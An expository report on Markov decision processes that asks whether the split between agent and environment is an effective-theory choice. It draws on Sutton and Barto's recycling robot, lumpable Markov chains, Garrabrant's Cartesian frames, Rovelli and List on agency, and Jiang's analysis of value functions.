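# Agent and environment as an effective theory: when the division made by Markov decision processes is useful

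## What does a Markov decision process separate?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which each choice affects later situations. It separates an agent, which chooses actions, from its environment, which is everything else. The environment responds to each action with a new situation and a reward, a number that scores the result. Researchers use MDPs mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. Control engineers make the same division, but call the agent the controller, the environment the plant and the action the control signal. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their widely used textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) apply the model to examples as different as a vat of bacteria, a robot arm and the choice of whether to have lunch.

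A robot and the office it works in are one physical system, governed by the same physics. The modeller divides that system into agent and environment. How good the division is depends on how much the resulting model leaves out and how well it still predicts what happens. Physicists judge any simplified description by the same criteria.

### The parts of the model

At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. One step later, the environment is in a state s′. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance of reaching s′ after action a in state s. For any given s and a, these probabilities sum to one, and together they make up the environment dynamics. Each transition also brings a reward, which is a single number.

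Rewards are how the model expresses a goal. The agent is to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. At γ = 0.9, the tenth reward is multiplied by about 0.39, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

The remaining piece is the policy, π(a|s), the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. In an MDP, this table of probabilities is the whole agent. If a robot's processor could run either a neural network or a list of rules, the two programs would be the same agent if they produced the same π.

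The Markov condition is that, given the present state and action, the next state and reward don't depend on anything earlier. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Suppose a robot's battery permanently holds its charge badly after it has once run flat. "Battery high" then doesn't meet the requirement, because two robots with full batteries and different histories face different futures. Adding a yes-or-no entry for "has run flat" to the state fixes the model. A modeller can always get the Markov property by enlarging the state in this way, since in the worst case the state can be the entire history, but a state that never recurs is of little use for learning from experience.

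Often the agent cannot see the state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers this case by adding observations. In state s the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o|s), and it has to act on what it observes. The hidden state still has the Markov property, but the sequence of observations generally doesn't, so older observations can carry information that the latest one lacks, and a policy with memory can beat one without. For example, a robot with no battery gauge could count its searches since the last charge and head for the charger after five. Formally, the memory is a variable m, and the policy gives the joint probability π(a,m′|o,m) of an action a and an updated memory m′.

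In both models, the agent and the environment affect each other only through a narrow interface. The agent sends actions, and the environment returns rewards and observations (or the state itself). Rewards come from the environment even when a circuit inside the robot computes them, because Sutton and Barto count whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment.

### Putting the two parts back together

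Once the policy is fixed, nothing remains open. In each state the policy supplies an action with a known probability, the environment responds with a known probability, and summing over the actions gives

K(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a).

K describes an ordinary Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends on the present one alone. No action enters from outside. Agent and environment together form a closed system, one whose next state depends on nothing beyond itself. The same product of π and P sits inside the Bellman equation, which gives the return v(s) to expect from each state under a policy:

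v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′)],

where r(s,a,s′) is the expected reward for that transition.

If the policy has memory, the chain runs on pairs (s,m):

K(s′,m′|s,m) = Σₒ Σₐ O(o|s) π(a,m′|o,m) P(s′|s,a).

The environment's state is then no longer enough to predict its own future. What the agent remembers belongs to the state of the whole.

Sutton and Barto's recycling robot collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. When the battery is high, the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. When it is low, the robot can also go home to recharge. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3, and the next step begins with the battery high. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses symbols for the transition probabilities. For this example, a search on a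 high battery leaves it high with probability 0.9, and a search on a low battery leaves it low with probability 0.6. The policy is to search whenever the battery is high and, when it is low, to search or recharge with equal probability.

| Battery now | Action | Chance that the policy picks it | Chance of high next | Chance of low next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Low | Search | 0.5 | 0.4 (after a rescue) | 0.6 |
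| Low | Recharge | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The third column is the agent and the last two are the environment. Multiplying the probability of each action by the probability of each outcome, then adding over the actions, gives the closed chain. A high battery stays high with probability 0.9. A low battery becomes high with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 and stays low with probability 0.3. In the long run the battery is high seven-eighths of the time, because moves from high to low (0.1 × 7/8) are then as frequent as moves from low to high (0.7 × 1/8).

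The 0.7 combines the probabilities of two different events, a rescue (0.2) and a planned recharge (0.5). The distinction doesn't matter for forecasting the battery level, but it does for changing the policy. If a search yields c cans on average, the coin-tossing robot earns c per step on a high battery and 0.5 × (0.6c − 0.4 × 3) = 0.3c − 0.6 on a low one, for an overall average of 0.9125c − 0.075. A robot that always recharges when low has a high battery ten-elevenths of the time and earns about 0.909c. Always recharging is therefore the better policy unless a search yields more than 22 cans on average.

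That comparison took the environment's columns from one policy and reused them under another. This is legitimate because P(s′|s,a) does not depend on π. In the model, a given action in a given state leads to the same distribution over next states, whatever policy produced the action. The closed chain K describes what happens under one policy, whereas keeping π and P separate also lets us predict what would happen under policies that nobody has tried. The division rests on the assumption that P stays the same when the policy changes, which can be false of the real world.

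### Effective theories

Two battery levels are a drastic summary of a battery, as a three-line policy is of a robot's electronics. Physicists call a description in few variables an effective theory if it predicts well within a stated range without tracking the underlying detail. *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (Ellis, 2020) adopts a definition by the philosopher of physics Elena Castellani, on which such a theory captures what is physically relevant in a given domain. The domain is part of the definition because an effective theory without a range of validity would just be a theory with details missing.

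A gas is the usual example. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity. An engineer who wants to know whether a tank will burst needs the volume, temperature and pressure. For a fixed amount of gas, any two of these give the third through the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. *Variations on chaos in physics* (2016) uses the example to show how little the molecules matter. The same law holds for single helium atoms and for the more complicated molecules of carbon dioxide, as long as their interactions are negligible, but it fails when the interactions are strong.

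Temperature is also less well defined in small systems, because it is in effect an average over the molecules. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) gives its relative fluctuation as about 1/√N for N particles. That is ten percent for a hundred molecules and less than one part in a hundred billion for the litre of air.

We can use an effective theory without first deriving it from the finer one. *Emergence* (2025) gives the example of thermodynamics, which engineers can rely on whether or not they have an atomic description of their materials. In the same way, we can model a person or an animal with an MDP without deriving the policy π from neurons, a derivation that is rarely available.

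### When is a summary enough?

Going from molecules to pressure is a coarse-graining, a map that sends many detailed states to one summary state. Most such maps are useless for prediction, because the future of the summary depends on details that the map has discarded. An effective theory needs closure, meaning that the summary variables must be enough to predict their own future. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, base their use of "effective" on this property and stress that it is special, since discarding information generally ruins prediction.

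*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple test of closure for dynamical systems in general. A summary is closed if one rule, applied to the summary alone, gives the same result for every detailed state x as moving x forward one step and then summarising it. In symbols, f(φ(x)) = ψ(f(x)), where f is the coarse-graining, φ moves the detailed state forward and ψ moves the summary forward.

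For Markov chains, John Kemeny and Laurie Snell turned this into a condition that we can check by adding transition probabilities. Suppose we sort the states into blocks and record only which block the chain is in. The chain is lumpable if all states within a block have the same total probability of moving to each block. According to the Kemeny–Snell theorem, as Chakraborty (2026) presents it in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, the record of blocks is itself a Markov chain from every starting distribution if and only if the original chain is lumpable.

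Kemeny and Snell's own example, which Atay and colleagues reuse, is the weather in the Land of Oz.

| Today | Sun tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Rain and snow each lead to sun with probability 1/4 and to more rain or snow with probability 3/4, so merging them into a single state, "bad weather", passes the test. The resulting two-state chain is exact, with bad weather always following sun. Knowing whether it is raining or snowing doesn't improve a forecast of sun.

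Merging sun and rain into "no snow" instead fails the test, because snow follows sun with probability 1/2 but follows rain with probability 1/4. On the first day after snow, sun and rain are equally likely, so the chance of snow on the next day is 37.5 percent. If that next day is also free of snow, it is four times as likely to be rainy as sunny, and the chance of snow on the day after it drops to 30 percent. The summary is "no snow" on both days, but the forecast also depends on how many days have passed since it snowed. The process therefore has memory, as it did in the case of the robot whose battery had once run flat.

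The Ehrenfest urn model, which Chakraborty works through, is a toy version of the gas that passes the test. N numbered balls lie in two urns, and at each step one ball, picked at random, moves to the other urn. There are 2ᴺ detailed arrangements, but suppose we keep only the number k of balls in the first urn. At each step, k falls by one with probability k/N and rises by one with probability (N − k)/N. By symmetry, these probabilities are the same whichever k balls are in the first urn, because the rule for moving balls doesn't depend on their numbers. The chain is therefore lumpable, and the current count is enough to give the exact probabilities of future counts. With a hundred balls in equilibrium, specifying the arrangement takes 100 bits, while specifying the count takes only about 4.4. The other 95 or so bits have no bearing on where the count goes next.

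A system with less symmetry needs a more detailed summary. Atay and colleagues simulate people who each hold one of two opinions and usually copy, but occasionally contradict, someone they meet. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the number of people holding the first opinion is a closed summary. If the people live in two communities with few links between them, that summary is no longer closed. Fifty people who hold the first opinion meet people who disagree far less often if they all live in one community than if they are spread over both. Counting them separately in each community restores closure. With fifty people in each community, this summary has 2,601 states, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ in the detailed description.

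Most uses do not require exact closure. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, call a summary approximately closed if the two routes differ by no more than a set tolerance for every detailed state in a given class. The modeller chooses the tolerance and the class, which together serve as the "stated range" in the definition of an effective theory.

The recycling robot's MDP likewise describes one closed system, which includes the office, its staff, the battery and the processor, and whose detailed state nobody will ever write down. "Battery high" stands for a vast number of arrangements of ions, and "search" for a vast number of patterns of current in chips and motors. The model treats these summary variables as closed, or nearly so. Unlike the theory of a gas, it also treats their dynamics as factorising into an agent part π and an environment part P, joined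 only by the interface. This report examines the claim that "agent" and "environment" are summary variables of one system, as pressure and temperature are of a gas, and that the division between them is good only within the range where it predicts.

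## Is the division between agent and environment a fact or a choice?

Someone who watches only the recycling robot's battery sees a sequence of high and low charge levels. From a long enough record, they can work out the closed chain K, but not how to divide it into a policy and an environment, because very different divisions produce the same record.

The original model, with its coin toss between searching and recharging on a low battery, is one such division. An all-environment model gives the agent a single action, "carry on", and sets P equal to the whole chain K, so the agent affects nothing. At the other extreme, an all-policy model has two actions, "go high" and "go low", and the battery always moves to the level that the action names. All the randomness is in the policy, which picks "go high" with the probability that K gives for the battery being high next, which is 0.9 if the battery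 is high now and 0.7 if it is low.

| Model | Actions on a low battery | Chance that the policy picks each | Chance of high next after each | Combined chance of high next | Share of time high, if only the policy on a low battery changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Search, recharge | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 1 | 0.7 | 80% to 91% |
| All-environment | Carry on | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 87.5% |
| All-policy | Go high, go low | 0.7, 0.3 | 1, 0 | 0.7 | 0% to 91% |

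These are three solutions out of infinitely many. With two actions on a low battery, the policy picks one of them with probability q, and the two lead to a high battery with probabilities x and y. The record demands only that

qx + (1 − q)y = 0.7,

which is one equation for three unknowns. Even if we somehow knew that q was one half, x could be anything from 0.4 to 1.

The models assign the same probability to every sequence of battery levels but differ in what would happen under another policy, as the last column shows. In the original model, no policy can keep a low battery low forever, because a robot that keeps searching eventually needs a rescue and starts again with a high battery. In the all-policy model, a robot that always commands "go low" keeps its battery low forever. The all-environment model allows no other policy. The division therefore concerns counterfactuals, that is, what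 would happen if the policy were different.

### What a record of actions adds

Suppose the record also lists the robot's actions. We can then count how often a search on a low battery ended in a rescue and how often a recharge worked, and so recover the 0.4 and the 1 separately. But this determines P only for actions that the robot took. The coin-tossing robot never waits on a high battery, so its record fits both an office where waiting uses no charge and one where waiting drains the battery. Probabilities for rare actions can be estimated, but only from a long record. It takes about a hundred searches to estimate the 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05, so a robot that searches only one time in a hundred when its battery is low will need about ten thousand such times.

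Recorded actions can also mislead if something missing from the state influenced both the action and the result. Suppose the office is cool on half of the steps, at random. A robot that searches with a low battery avoids draining it 80 percent of the time when the office is cool and 40 percent of the time when it is warm. If the staff send the robot to search only when the office is cool, the recorded rate of avoiding a drained battery is 80 percent, but it would be 60 percent for a robot that searched regardless of temperature. For this reason, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates an observational regime, in which the learner watches, from an interventional one, in which it chooses the action.

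A model of the coupled whole can even have a different structure from a model of the environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) compares three minimal models of the same histories. The environment model predicts observations for any future actions, the agent model predicts actions for any future observations, and the joint model predicts the record that the two parts produce together. Each model groups histories that give the same predictions into one state, and the three groupings can differ. If the robot starts with a high battery and always waits, and waiting uses no charge, the joint record is "high, wait, high, wait" forever. The joint model needs only one state to predict this perfectly, but the environment model needs two because it must also predict what would follow a search. In one of the paper's examples, the environment model needs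 infinitely many states. We also can't generally build the joint model by combining the states of the other two in an obvious way.

### Swapping the two sides

Counterfactuals distinguish the three models, but they don't yet determine which side of a division is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an interface as a set of at least two actions and a set of at least two observations. An agent is a function from histories that end in an observation to probabilities over the next action, and an environment is a function from histories that end in an action to probabilities over the next observation. Exchanging the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The battery, the charger and the office staff would then make up an agent with the actions "high" and "low", and the robot's processor would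 be its environment.

In a game of poker, Alice's actions are Bob's observations and vice versa, so each player is the other's environment. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* likewise treats the division as specific to an agent, since one agent's environment may contain many other agents, along with the wind and gravity.

The symmetry also holds for quantities that seem to belong to agents alone. Empowerment is the influence of an agent's actions on what it later observes, and plasticity is the influence of its observations on what it later does. Abel and colleagues measure both in bits, using directed information. For plasticity, this adds up, over all time steps, how much the observations so far help to predict the next action beyond what can be predicted from earlier actions. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. There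 is also a trade-off between an agent's plasticity and its empowerment, because their sum over a given stretch of time has a ceiling, which depends on the length of the stretch and the number of possible actions and observations. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse is in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, a coin toss determines whether the light is on and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn something at each step but has no influence. At the other end, the lever controls the light, so the mouse learns nothing from the light that it didn't already know from its own pulls.

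These measures differ across the three models of the robot. The all-environment agent has no empowerment because it has only one action. (Strictly, the definition of an interface requires a second action, so we add one that the agent never takes.) The all-policy agent has no plasticity, even though its policy differs between high and low batteries, because each battery level just repeats the last command. Both quantities are above zero only in the original model. Abel and colleagues speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if it has both empowerment and plasticity. That test would favour the original division over the two extremes, but because of the mirror result, the office passes it whenever the robot does.

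The MDP treats agent and environment differently. It attaches the reward to one side, and the modeller looks for the best policy π while holding the transition function P fixed. This asymmetry comes from the modeller's question. To find the best charger for a given robot, for example, the modeller would hold π fixed and vary P.

### Many frames for one world

Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a formalism that represents each division between agent and environment as a mathematical object, so that we can compare different divisions. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) begins with a set W of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world in W to every pair of an agent option and an environment option. We can write the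 frame as a matrix with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. In the first example, the agent's options are to carry an umbrella or not, and the environment's options are rain or sun.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun |

Transposing the matrix turns the weather into the agent.

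| | Umbrella | No umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Umbrella in rain | No umbrella in rain |
| Sun | Umbrella in sun | No umbrella in sun |

The four worlds are the same in both. Only one of them will be actual, and the rest of the matrix is counterfactual.

Garrabrant defines control and observation from the rows alone. An agent can ensure a property if every outcome in some row has it, and controls the property if it can both ensure and prevent it. In the upper table, the person controls whether there is an umbrella. An agent can observe a property if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following one if the property holds and the other if it doesn't. The person cannot observe the weather, because the matrix has no row for "umbrella if and only if it rains". To model somebody who has seen the forecast, Garrabrant adds that row and its opposite.

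| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always umbrella | Umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun |
| Never umbrella | No umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun |
| Umbrella only if rain | Umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun |
| Umbrella only if sun | No umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun |

Now the weather is observable. Transposing this larger matrix gives an agent whose two options are rain and sun. This agent controls the weather and observes nothing. So we can always swap the roles, but the swapped agent can have quite different powers, even though the powers matched in the two-by-two case.

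No property is both controllable and observable in the same frame, as long as the environment has at least one option. An agent that could both control and observe a property could adopt the policy of making it false if it is true and true if it is false, which is impossible in any world. What an agent controls also depends on which columns the modeller includes. If we add a column in which a meteor strikes and a person is never born, that person no longer controls anything, because no choice of row rules out the meteor.

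The three models of the robot fit into this scheme if W is the set of battery histories. Over two steps there are four histories: high-high, high-low, low-high and low-low. The all-environment model is a frame with one row and four columns. If we treat each complete list of commands as an option, the all-policy model has four rows and one column. These two models are each other's transposes, and the original model lies between them. The frames show which histories each side can bring about, but they leave out probabilities, such as the chance that a low battery becomes high.

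Frames also show what happens to an agent when we describe the world more coarsely. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, apply a coarse-graining map to every entry of the matrix and treat rows with identical entries as one act. Suppose we record only whether the person gets wet. "Always umbrella" and "umbrella only if rain" both become "dry, dry", and the other two rows both become "wet, dry". Once we merge the duplicates, the person who knows the forecast has the same two options as the person who doesn't. The description no longer shows that the person can observe the weather, although the person hasn't changed.

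Garrabrant and colleagues apply the same tools to a company, which can be described at one level as a single agent and at another as departments such as sales and finance, each with the others in its environment. The formalism allows all of these frames and doesn't rank them. It also assumes that an agent can freely choose a row. Whether any part of a physical system has such freedom is a question for physics and philosophy.

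### Agents as ignored physics

In *Agency in Physics* (2020), the physicist Carlo Rovelli starts instead from a world that follows physical laws throughout. He calls a system an agent when a given account neglects its physical links. For example, a gas heats up when something compresses it, such as a person pushing a piston or wind driving a mass of air down a mountainside. Someone studying the gas ignores what led the person or the wind to act and treats the compression as arbitrary, so both are agents in that account. In an account of the person's muscles or of the mountain weather, they would be ordinary parts of the mechanism.

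Rovelli distinguishes several kinds of agent by why we leave their behaviour unexplained. A meteorite that hits the Moon is an external agent, because someone who studies the lunar surface has no interest in where it came from. A computer that controls a door is an internal agent, with a complex mechanism that we could reconstruct. A random agent follows genuinely probabilistic laws. A man deciding whether to open a door is an independent agent, whose inner workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. (Rovelli also lists a supernatural agent, outside all physical law, and sees no interest in considering it.)

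The independent agent is the case that matters most to him. Suppose we describe the world, including the man, by macroscopic variables that normally come close to determining their own future. The man might do any of N things. The N possible histories are identical at this level of description until he chooses, and they differ afterwards. This is consistent with determinism, because a huge number of microscopic states fit the same macroscopic past and some of them lead to each outcome. The macroscopic variables no longer come close to determining their own future, because small details have had large effects.

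He adds a small thermodynamic model to explain why choices affect the future and not the past. A warm body, the "agent", occasionally touches a cooler "world" made of N parts. The parts even out their temperatures quickly compared with the time between contacts, whereas the agent cools slowly. Before a contact all N parts have the same energy. Afterwards one of them is hotter for a while, and anyone who measures the energies can see which. The contact has picked one of N alternatives, which is log₂N bits of information. If heat Q passes from temperature Tₐ to temperature T_w, entropy rises by

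ΔS = Q/T_w − Q/Tₐ,

and Rovelli argues that the information gained cannot exceed this increase. If the temperatures were equal, there would be no entropy to pay for a choice. The direction in time comes from the second law of thermodynamics.

The bound is extremely loose for anything we would normally call an agent, such as a person or a robot. With an agent at 310 kelvin and a world at 290, a choice between two alternatives requires a flow of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The model's agent is also just a warm object, with no observations, policy or preferences. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, object that Rovelli's notion covers every interacting system, and ask why we should then distinguish agency from interaction. They reserve the word for systems that process information about their surroundings into a model that informs later interactions.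 Even on their account, whether something is an agent depends on how we describe it. An atom can be an agent if we regard it as composed of particles, but not if we regard it as a single thing.

The objection is fair if we want to know what is special about people and robots. It matters less for the division in an MDP, where the agent may be as simple as a thermostat. Rovelli's account explains how a lawful system can look as if it had a free input. A list of available actions, with no policy attached, describes the ways in which the physics we have left out might affect the physics we have kept.

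### Agents as a level of description

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012), the philosopher Christian List accepts much the same picture of microscopic and macroscopic histories but draws a less deflationary conclusion. He distinguishes the physical state of the world from the agential state, which describes an agent and its surroundings in the terms of psychology or decision theory. A coarse-graining σ maps each physical state to an agential state. An action is agentially possible at some time if it occurs in at least one history with the same agential past.

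Suppose, for example, that the robot's coin toss is really its processor reading a register that holds 0 or 1 and changes by a fixed rule. When the battery is low, the robot searches if the register holds 0 and recharges if it holds 1. Each physical state then has exactly one future. If the agential description includes only "battery low", σ maps both physical states to the same agential state, from which both a search and a recharge are possible. List's general result is that determinism at the physical level is compatible with several open futures at the agential level.

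List and Pivato (2015), in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics*, place this in a general theory of systems, where a system is a set of possible histories with conditional probabilities over them. Applying σ to every history gives another system with its own possibilities and probabilities. The new system can be random when the underlying one is deterministic, or the reverse, and it may have symmetries that the physical system lacks. List and Pivato suggest that this could explain why some regularities about beliefs, desires and intentions are "real patterns", a phrase they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, rather than illusions caused by our ignorance of the physical details.

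Rovelli disagrees with List less than his conclusion that "agency is always nothing else than ignoring some physical links" suggests. He grants that high-level concepts make sense on their own and let us predict behaviour, and he thinks we are right to feel that the macroscopic future is open. They disagree about what this openness is. Rovelli thinks it reflects the limits of a description, while List thinks it is a feature of the agential level, as legitimate as anything else in a good theory at that level.

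### Does "effective theory" fit both accounts?

An effective theory needs closure, and Rovelli finds agency exactly where closure fails. This doesn't exclude agents from effective theories, because he means a stricter kind of closure, in which the macroscopic state must nearly determine what happens next. In a lumpable Markov chain, the macroscopic state only has to determine the probabilities of what happens next. The robot's battery chain fully meets this looser requirement, even though it fails the strict one at every coin toss.

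Rovelli's account therefore leaves room for two effective theories. If we know nothing about the policy π, P(s′|s,a) can still be a good theory of the environment, and the theory is closed once something supplies the action. The law for a compressed gas is like this, with the agent at the theory's boundary. If we do know π, we can add it and get a closed theory of agent and environment together. Rovelli discusses a similar case, a chess computer that picks its moves by rules, so that a high-level description is enough to account for them. He calls this an ordinary case of causal closure in a coarse-grained account, and he calls the computer an internal agent.

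List and Pivato's higher-level systems fit the label more directly, except that any map σ gives a higher-level system in their sense, even one that is useless for prediction. For example, recording only "snow" or "no snow" in the Land of Oz gives such a system, but it isn't closed. List adds something like the missing condition when he argues that we should take the agential level seriously because our best theories of human behaviour use it.

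Neither account determines where the boundary goes. List mentions that we could split each agential state into the agent's own state and that of its surroundings, but his argument doesn't depend on the split. A thorough realist about the agential level could still choose either the all-policy or the all-environment model of the robot.

### What a realist about agents can reply

List defends his view by arguing that we should accept whatever our best theories need, whether those are theories of particles or of people. His critics say that the physical level still matters. *Compatibilist libertarianism* describes an "atomic slit case" meant to show how physical information bears on what an agent can do. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, starts from assumptions List is committed to and builds a probabilistic model in which physical determinism rules out acting otherwise.

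This dispute is about whether an agent could have done something else given exactly the same complete physical state. MDPs don't depend on the answer. When we ask how the robot would fare if it always recharged, we are asking about a robot with a different program, and therefore a different physical state. An engineer can install that program and observe how the robot does. So the model's counterfactuals are true or false even if every physical event has only one possible successor.

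This gives the realist a better argument than the appeal to our best theories. The three models of the robot fit the same trajectories, but they differ in what they imply about a reprogrammed robot. The all-policy model implies that a robot whose processor issued the command "go high" at every step would never have a low battery, and an afternoon's test in the office would refute this. The all-environment model can't be refuted this way because it makes no predictions about other programs. Only the original model makes predictions about reprogrammed robots that could be both informative and correct.

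List and Pivato's approach is to group together all the models that we count as describing the same system. It treats the features that all models in a group share as real, and those on which they differ as artefacts of the description. If matching trajectories are enough to put two models in the same group, the division between agent and environment is an artefact, because the all-environment and all-policy models are in the same group as the original. If the models must also predict the same results when someone changes the program, the original's group excludes those two models, and the influence of a search or a recharge on the battery counts as real. The stricter grouping is the right one for anyone who intends to change the program.

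The modeller still has some freedom in where to draw the boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. Several of these may be consistent with every experiment. For example, we could correctly predict the effect of a new program whether we counted the robot's motors as part of the agent or part of the office. How often a search drains a low battery is a fact, but "search" is an action only because the modeller drew the boundary where the processor issues that instruction.

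## What changes when the boundary is moved?

An engineer who models a robot as an MDP has to decide whether its motors belong to the agent or to the environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* assigns whatever the agent cannot change at will to the environment. A motor can stall regardless of the voltage the controller commands, so motors, joints and sensors belong to the environment, and so do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. Rewards belong there too, because they define the agent's task and so have to be out of its reach, although some agents can tamper with them. The rule depends on control, not knowledge, so we may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still have to treat it as environment.

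One machine can contain several agents with different boundaries. For example, a high-level planner's decisions are part of the state for a low-level motor controller.

### Four boundaries for one driver

An exercise in the same chapter is about where to draw the boundary between agent and environment for someone driving a car, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one place to another. Each of the four boundaries it suggests gives a different MDP.

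| Boundary | Actions | What the state has to include | What the environment dynamics cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain and body | Muscle twitches | Limbs, fatigue, car, road, traffic | Muscles, pedals, engine, tyres, traffic |
| Body and car | Positions of the pedals and steering wheel | Speed, engine, road, traffic | Engine, brakes, tyres, traffic |
| Tyres and road | Torques on the tyres | Speed, road surface, traffic | Grip, the car's inertia, traffic |
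| Choice of trip | Destinations | Location, fuel, time of day | The entire drive, including the driver's skill |

At the first boundary, a tired leg is part of the environment's state. At the third, the leg, the pedals and the engine all belong to the agent, so the model has to represent a tired leg or a cold engine as part of the agent's memory. At the fourth, the agent is only the part of the driver that decides where to go. The driver's skill at the wheel belongs to the environment, so the chance of reaching the airport by noon changes as that skill improves. A time step also lasts a whole trip instead of a fraction of a second, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the value of a delayed reward falls far more slowly per hour.

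Moving the boundary doesn't change what happens on the road. Let u be a muscle command, b a pedal position, and B(b|s,u) the probability that the command produces that position. If the command affects the car only through the pedal, the closed chain is

K(s′|s) = Σᵤ Σ_b π(u|s) B(b|s,u) P(s′|s,b).

The product of π, B and P is the same whether we group B with π, which gives a policy over pedal positions, or with P, which gives an environment that responds to muscle commands.

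Suppose a driver sees an obstacle and always tries to brake. The foot reaches the pedal in time with probability 0.9. The car stops short of the obstacle with probability 0.8 if the foot is in time and 0.1 if it is late. The driver's chance of stopping short is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 in both the pedal model and the muscle model, but the highest chance any policy can achieve differs. In the pedal model, the action is pressing the brake, so a policy can press it in time on every occasion and raise the chance to 0.8. In the muscle model, the action is a command to the leg, and 0.73 is the maximum because no command makes the leg more reliable.

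Sutton and Barto's rule favours the muscle model here. Applied strictly, it would place the boundary even further in, since a nerve can also fail. But in ordinary driving the leg responds so reliably that the pedal model makes nearly the same predictions with a smaller state. The pedal model fails when the driver has a cramp or, as in the example, when tenths of a second matter. Sutton and Barto accept different boundaries for different purposes, and they hold that choosing the states, actions and rewards determines where the boundary is. The best place for it may also change over time. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. For example, a learner might have to think about pedals, while an experienced driver can think mostly about where to go.

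### One algorithm, two optimal values

The boundary also affects the central quantities of reinforcement learning theory, even if the learning program stays the same. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) starts with a program that learns to play a video game from the screen. A preprocessing step shrinks the high-resolution image before the neural network receives it. We can count this step as part of either the agent or the environment.

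The network is trained to estimate Q*(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. If shrinking the image is part of the agent, s is the full screen, and two screens that differ only in a distant missile can have different Q* values. If shrinking is part of the environment and erases the missile, the two screens become the same state, with a single Q* value for each action. The two versions would agree if the shrunken image were a closed summary that also preserved the rewards, but preprocessing rarely guarantees this.

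The algorithm is indifferent to the choice. Jiang analyses fitted Q-iteration, which learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions (s,a,r,s′). In each round it picks a function f from some class F, so as to bring f(s,a) as close as possible, in squared error, to

r + γ maxₐ′ g(s′,a′),

where g is the function from the round before. States enter only through the numbers that f and g assign to them. A given screen gets the same number whether we call the shrinking part of f or part of the game, so every error, every update and the final policy are identical.

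Proofs about the algorithm, however, often assume realizability, which means that Q* is in F. Jiang's smallest example is a contextual bandit, an MDP that lasts for a single step. It has two equally likely contexts, A and B, and one action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. F contains a single function, which predicts 0.5 in both contexts. A program that uses only this function can't distinguish A from B, so we can equally well describe the problem as having one context, in which the action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability.

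The standard theory guarantees that the value v of the learned policy satisfies

v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx)).

Here v* is the value of the optimal policy, and C measures how well the data cover the actions (it is 1 if there is only one action). The error from having limited data is ε, and we can set it to zero. ε_approx is the mean squared gap between Q* and the closest function in F.

| | Two contexts | One context |
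|---|---|---|
| Q* | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Learned function | 0.5 in both | 0.5 |
| ε_approx | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed value | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With only one action, every policy earns an average reward of 0.5. The guarantee of −0.5 is useless because no reward is below zero. The theory includes a penalty for the function's failure to distinguish A from B, although none of the program's decisions depend on the difference.

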